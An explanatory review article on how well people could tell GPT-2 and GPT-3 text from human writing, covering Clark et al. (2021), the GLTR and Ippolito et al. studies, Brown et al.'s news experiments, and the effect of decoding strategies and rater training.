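# Human detection of GPT-2 and GPT-3 text: the findings before and alongside Clark et al. (2021)

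## What did Clark et al. find, and how is human detection measured?

Human detection of machine-generated text is the task of telling, from the words alone, whether a person or a computer program wrote a passage. Researchers usually test it by showing people a mixture of both kinds of text and asking who or what wrote each passage. Detection accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. When half the passages come from a machine, the chance level, or the accuracy expected from guessing, is 50%.

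Between 2019 and 2023, several groups ran tests of this sort on OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The best-known result comes from *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), which found that untrained people named the source correctly 49.9% of the time when tested with GPT-3. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the ACL-IJCNLP conference on computational linguistics and is still a standard reference. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites it among the evidence that human readers perform close to chance.

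### How GPT-2 and GPT-3 produce text

GPT-2 and GPT-3 work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, called the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A separate rule, called the decoding strategy, uses those probabilities to choose one token. The program adds it to the text and repeats the process until the passage is long enough.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (numbers set during training). OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and withheld the full model until November 2019 for fear of misuse. The developers had already noticed weaknesses that an attentive reader might catch, such as repetition, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water.

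GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no further training, and called this the few-shot setting. For instance, if the prompt contains a few complete recipes followed by the title of a new one, the model will write the new recipe in the same format.

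The decoding strategy matters for detection because readers see only its output. Suppose the model has five candidates for the next word, with probabilities 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Three common adjustments change the odds as follows (rounded):

| Candidate | Model's probability | Temperature 0.7 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
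| C | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Sampling with temperature t raises each word's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the likely words, but every word stays possible. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words, here two, and chooses at random among them in proportion to their probabilities. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top words whose probabilities add up to at least p, here three words, since 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.85.

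Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after examining the failures of other decoding methods. When they searched for the most probable continuation, GPT-2 repeated the same phrase in a loop. When they sampled from the full distribution, the text became incoherent, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens are together probable enough to appear regularly. Top-k sampling removes those tokens, but a small fixed k makes the text bland where hundreds of words would fit, and a large one allows bad choices where only one or two words make sense. Nucleus sampling instead varies the number of candidate tokens with the context. Lowering the temperature also improves quality but reduces variety. An accuracy figure for detecting "GPT-2 text" therefore applies only to GPT-2 with the decoding strategy used.

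### The experiment

Clark and colleagues recruited 780 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people are paid per small task. The workers had to be in the United States and have completed more than 1,000 tasks, with an acceptance rate above 95%. Each saw one kind of text (stories, local news or recipes) and one model (the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, or GPT-3), which made six groups of 130. Each worker judged five passages for US$1.25, giving 3,900 judgements.

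For each kind of text, the team collected 50 human passages and generated 50 with each model. The human stories were Reddit posts that open with "Once upon a time". The news came from 15 local newspapers, and the recipes from a large collection scraped from the web. Both models received three human-written examples of the genre, followed by an opening to continue. The opening was "Once upon a time" for a story, a headline and first sentence for a news article, and a title and ingredient list for a recipe. The team sampled at temperature 0.7, the default for GPT-3 at the time. They dropped texts under 100 words and cut the rest at the first sentence ending after the hundredth word. They regenerated eleven stories that had largely copied one of the examples, but they describe no selection for quality.

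Raters labeled each passage as definitely human-written, possibly human-written, possibly machine-generated, or definitely machine-generated. They then had to explain their choice or suggest what would make the text more human-like. For the analysis, Clark and colleagues merged the four answers into two. The basic instructions told raters to judge only the text after the bolded, human-written opening and did not indicate how many passages were machine-generated.

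With GPT-2, raters were right 57.9% of the time, significantly better than chance. Their accuracy was 62% on stories, 57% on news and 55% on recipes, though the recipe figure on its own was not significantly above 50%. With GPT-3, overall accuracy fell to 49.9%, with 48% on stories, 51% on news and 50% on recipes. There were 390 raters per model, enough to put the true average for GPT-3 within two or three points of 50%. Raters' confidence was similar for both models, with about half of the answers in every group being "definitely" human or "definitely" machine.

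Some design choices may have affected these numbers. Clark and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with three examples to keep it comparable with GPT-3. They concede that people did not normally prompt GPT-2 this way, and it may have written worse as a result. The human stories were unfiltered social media posts, which were probably easier for GPT-3 to match than edited fiction would have been. Careless raters are a less likely explanation for the chance result, because the team excluded 445 participants (18.6%) across this experiment and the training experiment that followed for explanations that were copied, vague or inconsistent with their answers.

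### What an accuracy of 50% can hide

On a balanced set, a rater who guesses at random and a rater who always answers "human" both have an accuracy of 50%, even though the random guesser catches half of the machine texts and the other rater catches none. Recall, the share of machine-written texts that raters correctly identify, measures this difference.

In the GPT-3 news group, recall for machine-written articles was 0.37 and overall accuracy was 0.51. For every 50 machine articles and 50 human ones, this means raters correctly identified 18 or 19 of the machine articles and 32 or 33 of the human ones. They also labeled 31 or 32 of the machine articles "human", so they gave that answer about two-thirds of the time for both kinds of article. Across all three GPT-3 groups, between 62% and 66% of the answers were "human".

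Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, gives each half of this its own number. Sensitivity is the ability to tell the two kinds of text apart, and the criterion is the tendency to prefer one answer. Laubrock points out that a lean towards "human" moves only the criterion, because it affects all texts alike. If H is recall and F is the share of human texts that raters wrongly call machine-written, then

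d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into its position on a standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means no ability to discriminate, and a positive c means a lean towards "human". For GPT-3 news, H is 0.37 and F about 0.35, which puts d′ at roughly 0.05 and c at roughly 0.36. The GPT-2 news group had an accuracy of 0.57 and a recall of 0.47, or a d′ of about 0.36 and a c of about 0.26. So the lean was already there with GPT-2 and grew somewhat. What nearly disappeared was the ability to discriminate.

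One way to remove raters' bias toward answering "human" is to show them texts in pairs, one from each source, and ask which is which. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, did this with more than 3,800 people, using short written answers to questions about stories. Raters did better than chance against both GPT-4 and GPT-5, with lower sensitivity for GPT-5. The texts and the task differ too much from those in Clark et al. to compare d′ values directly. Zhao and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. It separated human from GPT-5 answers with 92.5% accuracy, far better than the raters did. Chance-level accuracy among human raters is therefore weak evidence that two sets of texts are the same, because the texts may contain clues that raters don't use.

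Averages can also hide differences between raters. Someone guessing on five texts has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so about a dozen of the 390 GPT-3 raters should have had a perfect score by luck. Five judgements per person are too few to tell a skilled reader from a lucky one. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had far fewer people each judge many more texts, in batches of 60 articles. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 56.7% of the GPT-4o articles but wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five frequent users caught 92.7% of the GPT-4o articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of those five was wrong only once over 300 articles from several models.

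Such readers seem to be uncommon in most studies' samples. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of machine-written news, found no significant difference between participants' scores for human and machine text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, and only two of the 24 results on text were clearly above 50%. That count may slightly understate people's ability, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of raters, and many of the studies had fewer than 25. Still, Clark et al.'s finding for untrained readers has held up well on much newer models.

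### Three short trainings

Clark and colleagues next tested whether a few minutes of training would help. They repeated the GPT-3 experiment with 1,170 new workers, again 130 per group, and gave each worker one of three types of training before the task.

- **Instructions.** Raters read a short note telling them to watch for repetition and factual errors, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style.
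- **Examples.** Raters judged three practice texts, and after each one saw the correct answer with a short explanation.
- **Comparison.** Raters saw the same three practice texts, each beside a text from the opposite source with the same opening, and picked the machine's. They then got the answer and the explanation.

Accuracy is in per cent below, with recall in brackets.

| Model and training | Overall accuracy | Stories | News | Recipes |
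|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, none | 58 | 62 (56) | 57 (47) | 55 (40) |
| GPT-3, none | 50 | 48 (36) | 51 (37) | 50 (34) |
| GPT-3, instructions | 52 | 50 (42) | 56 (43) | 50 (33) |
| GPT-3, examples | 55 | 57 (53) | 53 (45) | 56 (51) |
| GPT-3, comparison | 53 | 56 (57) | 52 (48) | 51 (46) |

Only the examples produced a significant overall gain in accuracy, and that gain was not significant in any single domain. Most of it came from stories, where accuracy rose by nearly nine points. Clark and colleagues suggest that the examples may have corrected people's belief that machines cannot write anything creative.

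Recall rose much more than accuracy did, and the same arithmetic on 50 machine and 50 human texts shows why. Story raters trained with examples caught 26 or 27 machine texts, compared with 18 for untrained raters, and still accepted about 30 of the human texts, so they were better at telling the two apart. Recipe raters trained with comparisons caught 23 machine texts instead of 17 but accepted only 28 human recipes instead of 33, so they were mostly just more inclined to call any recipe machine-written.

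The comparison training's weak results are a little surprising, because Karpinska et al. (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, found that workers' ratings of machine text improved when they saw human text alongside it. In Clark et al., however, raters saw the pairs only during training and then judged single passages. The training also used only three practice texts, since the team deliberately kept it light to preserve the quick and cheap format that researchers commonly use. The results therefore don't show that training in general doesn't work.

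### What raters looked at

The written explanations give some idea of why untrained people did so badly. Clark and colleagues categorized 150 randomly chosen explanations from the GPT-3 groups, allowing more than one label per explanation. Of the labels, 47% concerned form (grammar, spelling, style, level of detail and repetition), 25% concerned content (factual accuracy, consistency, common sense and coherence), and 28% concerned what the rater believed machines can or cannot do.

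Grammar, spelling and style were poor guides, because GPT-3 wrote fluently and people make spelling mistakes. Raters also drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence, with some taking errors as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was close to zero. Beliefs about what machines can do also misled raters. One reasoned that a text with quotations had to be human, since an AI cannot interview anybody, and another decided that robots know nothing about love. Mistakes like these lead raters to answer "human", and they probably explain much of the overall bias towards that answer.

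After the examples training, content rose to 50% of the labels and form fell to 32.5%. Raters were now paying attention to more useful clues, but their accuracy had risen by only five points. A small pilot study suggests that repetition is also a useful clue, although it counts as form. In that study, the most accurate raters tended to mention repetition and were less likely to mention style. Graduate students in language processing mentioned repetition, factual accuracy and common sense more often than crowd workers did.

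Clark and colleagues say the results of earlier experiments are "not directly comparable to ours" because the set-up, data and participants differed. Those experiments include one by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues (2020), who tested trained raters on GPT-2, and one by Brown and colleagues, who asked people to spot news articles written by GPT-3. RoFT, a guessing game that Liam Dugan and colleagues launched in 2020, is even harder to compare with the others because players look for the sentence at which a machine takes over from a human writer, and a random guess is right only about one time in ten.

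## How well could people recognise GPT-2 text?

Clark and colleagues tested crowd workers on GPT-2 and found an accuracy of 57.9%, a little better than guessing. Two earlier studies of GPT-2 found accuracies between about 50% and 72%, depending on the raters, the help they had and the decoding strategy used to generate the text.

### Students with and without a visual aid

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presented a program that colours each word of a text by how predictable it is. At each position, the program uses a language model to rank the vocabulary from the most to the least probable next word. A word in the top 10 is coloured green, one in the top 100 yellow, one in the top 1,000 red, and anything lower purple. GPT-2's output tends to be green and yellow, because common decoding strategies favour probable words. In the texts the team compared, words from outside the top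 100 were about 2.4 times as common in human writing as in machine-generated text.

To see whether the colours helped, the team recruited 35 volunteers from a university class on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colours, had a short tutorial, and then judged five more with them, under a 90-second limit. Each round contained two GPT-2 texts sampled at temperature 0.7, two *New York Times* texts, and one text by Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s program for writing up local sports and election results.

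In Gehrmann and colleagues' study, students scored 54.2% without the colour highlighting and 72.3% with it. The paper calls the first figure barely above chance, but 50% is the wrong baseline because only 40% of the texts were real. A student who answered "fake" every time would have scored 60%. The students instead judged 56% of the texts to be real, and someone who answered "real" at random at that rate would have scored about 49%.

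Together, the accuracy and the trust rate imply that students trusted about 63% of the real texts and 51% of the machine ones. On a balanced set, that would be an accuracy of about 56%, close to the crowd workers' 57.9% in Clark et al. (The paper gives 51.4% as the trust rate for GPT-2 alone, with 68.6% for Heliograf, but 51.4% fits its other numbers only if it covers all the machine texts.)

The students clearly beat even the 60% yardstick when they could see the colours. The colours may not account for all of the 18-point gain, because the coloured round always came second, after the tutorial and some practice.

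### Crowd workers and students on the same task

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues ran a larger test without any visual aid in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019, usually dated 2020, when it came out at a conference). They used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, about half as many as the version in Clark et al. They generated text with top-k sampling (k = 40), nucleus sampling (p = 0.96) and sampling from the full, untruncated distribution. The prompt was a single token from a real web page, so raters had to judge the text itself and not how well it followed an opening. The test set had 50 texts from each sampling method and 150 human-written excerpts from the kind of web pages used to train GPT-2.

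Raters first saw 16 tokens, about a dozen words, and gave one of the same four answers that Clark and colleagues later used. The excerpt then doubled in length, and they could keep or change their answer. This continued until they had seen all 192 tokens. After the last answer, the interface showed whether they had been right.

The first raters were Mechanical Turk workers, who gave 900 judgements. Their accuracy was around 50% even at full length, and over 70% of their "definitely" votes were for "human". The team then repeated the study with 22 university students, whom the paper calls "expert raters". The students trained by going through ten examples as a group, four human and six machine-written, which the researchers had picked to show the range of both. At full length the students were right 71.4% of the time, and only 52.1% of their "definitely" votes were for "human".

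The students' accuracy rose as they saw more text. On short excerpts, they mostly erred by taking machine text for human text, but by 192 tokens they made the opposite mistake about as often. They also needed much less text to settle on "human" than on "machine". This suggests that readers assume a text is human until they find something wrong with it.

Among the ten students who judged at least 26 texts each, accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 84.6%. Ippolito and colleagues cite their best raters, who scored 85% or higher, as evidence that people can do this task very well, but everyone above 85% had judged 14 texts or fewer. Some of the spread is also luck, since the margin of error on 50 judgements is about 13 percentage points either way.

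Two randomly chosen raters agreed on only 59% of excerpts, which is what 71.4% accuracy would produce if raters made their mistakes independently. Both would be right 51% of the time (0.714²) and both wrong 8% of the time (0.286²). If mistakes were independent, pooling answers would also improve accuracy, and a majority vote of three raters with this accuracy would be right about 80% of the time.

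Uchendu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Does Human Collaboration Enhance the Accuracy of Identifying LLM-Generated Deepfake Texts?*, asked people which of three paragraphs in a news article came from GPT-2. Crowd workers were about 6 percentage points more accurate when they could see others' answers. People with degrees in English or a related field were about 13 points more accurate when they discussed the question live.

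### Why the text that fooled people was easy for a classifier

Ippolito and colleagues also trained automatic classifiers on the same kinds of text. They trained the main one, a version of Google's language model BERT, separately for each decoding strategy on roughly 200,000 machine texts and as many human ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 192-token texts. The last column gives the accuracy of a much simpler classifier that only counts how often each token occurs.

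| Decoding strategy | Students | BERT classifier | Token counts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 64 | 88 | 79 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 77 | 81 | 60 |
| Untruncated | 71 | 79 | 59 |

Top-k text was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the classifiers, which is the finding in the paper's title. Part of the explanation is that untruncated sampling picks more rare words. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.96 removes at most 4% of the probability at each step, so untruncated sampling will draw up to seven or eight of every 192 tokens from the part removed. A single odd word can produce a contradiction or send the passage off topic, which people notice. Raters recognised one excerpt as machine-generated after reading that Atlanta was the information hub of the nation's capital.

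Top-k sampling with k = 40 prevents most of these blunders but uses common words too often. At the first position after the prompt, just 500 different tokens made up 80% of its choices, compared with at least 1,100 for human text and the other two strategies. Nobody reading a single passage would notice this, but a program that counts words can detect it, as the last column shows.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, had already given a more general account. Let p_human(x) be the probability that a person would write text x, and p_model(x) the probability that the model would. On a balanced set, the best possible judge answers "human" exactly when

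p_human(x) > p_model(x).

Readers have some sense of how likely a person is to write a given sentence, but almost no sense of how likely the model is to produce it. If a person might well have written every sentence, readers have no reason to suspect the text, even if the model produces such sentences far too often.

Hashimoto and colleagues measured this with a model that writes headlines for news stories. They had crowd workers rate how typical each headline was, and used the ratings to classify headlines as human or machine. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 made the machine headlines much harder to identify from the ratings alone, and accuracy fell from 71% to 54%. But it made them easier to identify when the classifier also used the model's own probabilities, and accuracy rose from about 74% to 87%.

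The human results in Ippolito et al.'s table are less reliable than the classifier results. Each of the three student figures is based on 74 to 87 judgements of machine text, giving a margin of error of about seven points either way. The team treats nucleus and untruncated text as equally difficult for people, so the gap between 77% and 71% deserves little weight. The claim about people therefore depends on the contrast between one top-k setting and two similar, looser strategies.

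The classifiers' advantage also depended on which sampling method had produced their training text. The BERT classifier trained on top-k text was right only 43.8% of the time on untruncated text, which is worse than guessing, and the one trained on untruncated text scored 47.8% on top-k. Only the classifier trained on nucleus text did well on all three types, with 78% to 81% accuracy. GLTR's statistics gave different results in different studies. In Gehrmann and colleagues' data, a classifier based on the four colour counts had an AUC of 0.87, meaning that it ranked a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one 87% of the time. Ippolito and colleagues got between 0.52 and 0.56 with the same four counts. They suspect that the human texts explain the difference, since theirs resembled GPT-2's training data, while those in the GLTR study came from newspapers, scientific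 abstracts and children's books.

The classifier side of the trade-off still holds for newer models. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) generated text with Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B model under 37 decoding settings. Binoculars, a detector that looks for unusually predictable wording, had an AUC of 0.99 at k = 10, 0.95 at k = 50 and 0.64 at k = 1,000. At a temperature of 1.1, its AUC fell to 0.02, which means it ranked nearly all the machine texts as more human than the real ones. Dubois and colleagues call text from such high temperatures nonsensical. A person would presumably spot it at once, though they did not test this.

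### Why did Clark et al.'s crowd workers do better?

Later papers often leave out Ippolito et al.'s crowd workers. Clark and colleagues cite only the 71.4%, and so does *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), which Ippolito co-wrote. Uchendu and colleagues make the opposite mistake and list the study among those in which people did no better than chance. In the study, people without training were close to guessing, but students with some training were not. Clark and colleagues later found much the same for untrained people with GPT-3, a much stronger model than GPT-2.

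It also makes Clark et al.'s GPT-2 result harder to explain. Their workers had no training either, and they judged shorter texts from a larger version of GPT-2, which should have made the task harder. Yet they were right 57.9% of the time. No study has tested why, so any explanation is conjecture.

- **Decoding.** The temperature of 0.7 in Clark et al. avoids many rare-word blunders but can make text repetitive, which is a useful clue for raters. On the other hand, two-thirds of Ippolito et al.'s machine texts came from the looser strategies, which should have been easier for people.
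- **Type of text.** Stories, news and recipes have a familiar shape, and GPT-2 may have written them badly because of the unusual three-example prompt. Ippolito et al.'s human texts were miscellaneous web excerpts, some with formatting damage from the removal of HTML code. Even the students often took damaged excerpts for machine text.
- **Careless workers.** Clark and colleagues excluded nearly a fifth of their participants. Ippolito and colleagues slipped in questions that stated which answer to pick, and crowd workers got 17% of them wrong. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. If a fifth of the judgements were blind guesses and the rest were as good as those in Clark et al., accuracy would still be about 56%.

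Of the three possible causes, the texts seem the most likely. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because Ippolito and colleagues give no exact figure for the crowd workers and say only that their accuracy "hovered around 50%".

### Training, or better raters?

The study cannot show how much of the difference between the crowd workers' score of about 50% and the students' 71.4% came from the ten training examples. The students were also from a different population, saw the researchers' examples in a group session, and seem to have paid closer attention, getting 91.8% of the check questions right compared with the crowd workers' 83%.

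Other studies suggest that being a student or reading carefully is not always enough to recognise generated text. In the GLTR experiment, students in a language processing class did little better than guessing without the tool's colour highlighting, although the time limit may have hurt them. Nonexperts in Russell and colleagues' study were paid $2 per article and had to write a paragraph explaining each answer, but they were still near chance on GPT-4o text. In Clark et al., training with three practice examples raised accuracy by only five percentage points, though the text came from GPT-3 rather than GPT-2.

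Karpinska et al. come closer to isolating the effect of the choice of raters, because they gave crowd workers and English teachers the same task and trained neither group. The task was to rate stories, not to detect machine-written ones. The team fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2 on stories from Reddit and sampled with p = 0.9. Three crowd workers and three teachers scored each of 200 human and 200 GPT-2 stories, all at most 150 words long, from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The table lists the average for human stories first, then for GPT-2 stories. The crowd workers' scores for human stories are ranges because the team repeated that part on three days.

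| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one story at a time | 3.86–4.00 / 3.94 | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 | 3.37–3.73 / 3.42 |
| Crowd workers, stories side by side | 3.83 / 3.82 | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.48 / 2.99 |
| English teachers, one story at a time | 4.50 / 4.56 | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

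The teachers rated the human stories clearly higher on everything except grammar, where GPT-2 did just as well. Crowd workers who saw one story at a time hardly distinguished between the two. They could see the difference when they were shown a human story and a GPT-2 story together, and then marked GPT-2 down on the same three qualities as the teachers did. Part of the problem was that many workers rushed. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story.

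Karpinska et al. found a similar preference among three more teachers, whom they hired on the freelance platform Upwork. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, hired another three, who rated how well the sentences fitted together at 4.29 for human stories and 3.19 for GPT-2's.

Readers can rate a text as incoherent without recognizing that a machine wrote it. Karpinska et al. did not tell their teachers that a program had written half of the stories, and the teachers spent time trying to work out what the writer of a muddled one had meant. The best evidence on detection comes from Uchendu and colleagues, in whose study English graduates picked out the GPT-2 paragraph more often than crowd workers did, both alone and in groups.

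Raters' experience with the task may matter as well as their background. The teachers in Karpinska et al. said they needed to rate 10 to 20 stories before their scores settled. Most crowd workers in that study rated only one or two stories, and those in Clark et al. judged five texts each.

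## How well could people recognise GPT-3 news articles?

Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, also tested whether people could recognise its news articles. Readers were right 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. The team ran the same test on seven smaller versions of the model, so the results show how detection changed as models grew.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the gradual release of GPT-2, describes a Cornell University study in which people found fake news from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. But the researchers had picked the best samples by hand, and people can find an article credible without having a view on who wrote it. Brown and colleagues asked directly about authorship and used a program to choose the samples.

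### Twenty-five headlines

The team took 25 headlines and subtitles published in early 2020 on Newser, a website that summarises stories from other outlets. None of the articles were in the models' training data. Each prompt contained three earlier news articles, followed by the new headline and subtitle. The earlier articles were necessary because news made up a smaller share of GPT-3's training data than of GPT-2's. Without them, GPT-3 often treated a news sentence as a tweet and added replies.

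Each model generated five articles per headline, and a program kept the one closest in length to the real article. This meant nobody could choose the most convincing version, and it made length less useful as a clue. The smallest model's articles were still shorter, averaging 188 words, while the real articles and GPT-3's both averaged 216.

About 80 people in the United States took the test for each model. The team recruited them through Positly, a service that keeps a list of high-performing Mechanical Turk workers, and paid them $12 for a quiz that should have taken about an hour. Nobody could take part twice, so each model had its own group of readers. The readers had no training. The team told them not to look anything up, and excluded 97 people who failed a check on this.

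Each quiz had 25 articles, 12 or 13 of them machine-written. The quiz had two versions, and each headline appeared with the real article in one and the model's article in the other. Readers chose from five answers, from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Brown and colleagues dropped the "I don't know" answers, calculated each reader's accuracy on the rest, and averaged the results.

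Another group read deliberately bad articles from a small model with no examples in its prompt and extra randomness in its word choice. This control shows how well people recognise generated text when the signs are obvious, and whether they are paying attention.

### Accuracy and model size

| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (deliberately bad) | 86% | 83–90% | 3.6% |
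| GPT-3, 125 million parameters | 76% | 72–80% | 4.9% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% | 6.0% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% | 8.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% | 7.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% | 7.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% | 6.2% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% | 7.1% |
| 175 billion (the full GPT-3) | 52% | 49–54% | 7.8% |

A straight line fitted to the eight GPT-3 results falls by six or seven percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. But accuracy was almost the same at 350 million parameters as at 6.7 billion, a 19-fold increase, and most of the decline came below 350 million and above 6.7 billion.

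Against the overall trend, people recognised the 760-million-parameter model's articles more often than those of the model half its size. Its readers may have been unusual, since the team excluded 24 of the 81 people in that group, far more than in any other. The articles may also have been unusual. Each model produced only one article per headline for the quiz, so a few clumsy ones could raise the average by several points. The intervals in the table don't account for this, because they reflect differences between readers. Small differences between neighbouring models therefore mean little, but the overall trend is much more reliable because the smallest and largest models are 24 points apart.

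Readers also spent more time on articles from the larger models. Brown and colleagues see this as further evidence that these articles were harder to distinguish from human-written ones. It also counts against the idea that accuracy fell because people stopped trying.

### How close is 52% to guessing?

Brown and colleagues describe the result for the full GPT-3 as "barely above chance", but the interval of 49% to 54% includes 50%, so readers may not have done better than chance. The paper's significance tests don't resolve this, because they compare each model with the control, whose articles were deliberately bad, and not with 50%. The p-value for GPT-3 (about 10⁻³⁴) therefore shows only that its articles were harder to spot than the control's. The data would also fit a true accuracy of 53% or 54%, which would mean that readers had a slight ability to tell the difference.

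The width of the interval also gives a rough idea of how much readers differed. With 71 readers left after exclusions, it implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Guessing on 23 articles (25 minus a typical number of "I don't know" answers) would give about 10, so luck could explain nearly all of the variation, and a sizeable group of skilled readers is unlikely. In the control group, the standard deviation was about 15 points, while luck alone would give only about 7. People clearly differed in how well they spotted bad text, but those differences mostly disappeared with GPT-3.

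Many individual readers scored below 50%, which Brown and colleagues mention when pointing out that accuracy could drop below chance if a model's articles were consistently more impressive than human ones. But about half of readers would score below 50% if everyone were guessing, so the low scores are not evidence that GPT-3 wrote better than journalists.

### The most and least convincing articles

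The average hides large differences between texts. Accuracy on individual GPT-3 articles ranged from 12% to 61%.

The 12% article was about a split in the United Methodist Church over gay marriage. About 35 people saw each machine-written article, so only about four recognised this one. Guessing would almost never produce such a low figure, so something about the article must have convinced people that a person wrote it. Like a real news summary, it credits its information to the *Washington Post*, gives a membership figure and puts the split in historical context. Some of that history is wrong. The article says a breakaway in 1968 created the Evangelical United Brethren Church, but that church actually merged with the Methodists that year. Readers who didn't already know this couldn't check, because they weren't allowed to look anything up.

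The 61% article was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix promising to wear the same tuxedo to every awards show. In it, the television host Megyn Kelly tells him three times that he can change his mind, and the conversation makes little sense. Brown and colleagues list repetition and non sequiturs as signs of machine-written text, along with factual errors and odd phrasing. Still, about two in five readers who gave an answer thought a person had written the article.

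Even the highest figure, 61%, could have come from guessing, because the margin of error for 35 readers is about 16 points either way. If everyone had tossed a coin for every article, the best-recognised of the 25 would probably have reached about 67%. The actual maximum was lower, which suggests that average recall was below 50% and that these readers leaned towards answering "human", as those in Clark et al. did. This is only an inference, because Brown and colleagues give no separate figures for human and machine articles.

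### Articles of about 500 words

Ippolito and colleagues had found that people recognised GPT-2 text better when they saw more of it, up to 192 tokens. Brown and colleagues cite this as the reason for a second, smaller experiment with longer articles.

The researchers chose 12 world news stories published by Reuters in late 2019, with an average length of 569 words. They gave GPT-3 one other Reuters article as an example, followed by the headline and location of the new story. GPT-3's versions averaged 498 words. About 80 people took a 12-article quiz with GPT-3's articles, and about 80 others took one with articles from the control model. To encourage careful reading, the researchers added comprehension questions and showed each article in three stages, 30 seconds apart.

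Accuracy was 88% for the control and again 52% for GPT-3, with a 95% interval of 48% to 57%. "I don't know" answers rose to 10.6% for GPT-3, from 7.8% for the shorter articles. Given the width of the interval, the extra length could have raised accuracy by a few points, but not by enough to make people reliable.

This does not necessarily contradict the GPT-2 result. The people who did better on longer texts in that experiment were students who had seen ten examples, while Brown and colleagues' readers had no training. More text gives people more chances to find a mistake, but perhaps only if they know which mistakes to look for. GPT-3 may also have made fewer noticeable mistakes per page than GPT-2. The two experiments can't separate these explanations, because they used different models and readers.

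The second experiment also cannot isolate the effect of length within GPT-3, because the longer articles came from a different news outlet, fewer examples were used in the prompt, and the reading procedure was slower. The comprehension questions and staged display should, if anything, have helped readers, so the lack of improvement is more striking.

### Agreement with Clark et al.

Clark and colleagues found 51% accuracy on GPT-3 news, almost the same as Brown and colleagues' 52%, although they used different workers and shorter, local stories. They also paid workers about half as much per text (25 cents instead of 48) and gave them no "I don't know" option. Because accuracy was so similar despite these differences, the result is unlikely to be due to an unusual set of articles or one careless group of workers.

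The two studies can also be compared, but only roughly, at a smaller model size. People were 62% accurate with the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, and 57% accurate on news with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 in Clark et al. Both figures are above chance and well below people's accuracy on the control articles. Brown et al. used longer articles, which may explain some of the difference. The training data may also explain some of it, because GPT-2's contained a larger share of news, which could have made it better at writing news than a GPT-3 model of similar size.

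Clark and colleagues, who worked at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got the same answer, which also helps with the worry that OpenAI was testing its own product in the original experiment. A convincing result made GPT-3 look impressive, although OpenAI's paper also treats convincing fake news as a risk of misuse.

Brown and colleagues also tested only one genre, with 37 headlines across the two experiments. Their readers judged each article without the usual help, such as knowing who published it or searching for the same story elsewhere. The 52% therefore measures how well untrained people can judge the words alone, and is weaker evidence of how often fake news online would fool them.

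### News detection in 2026

More recent evidence on news is thin. The most direct test is *Can Humans Tell?*, which collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, most of them university-educated Europeans. They used separate sliders to rate whether a person or a machine wrote each short news text and whether it seemed real or fake. Separating the two questions makes sense because who wrote a story doesn't determine whether it is true.

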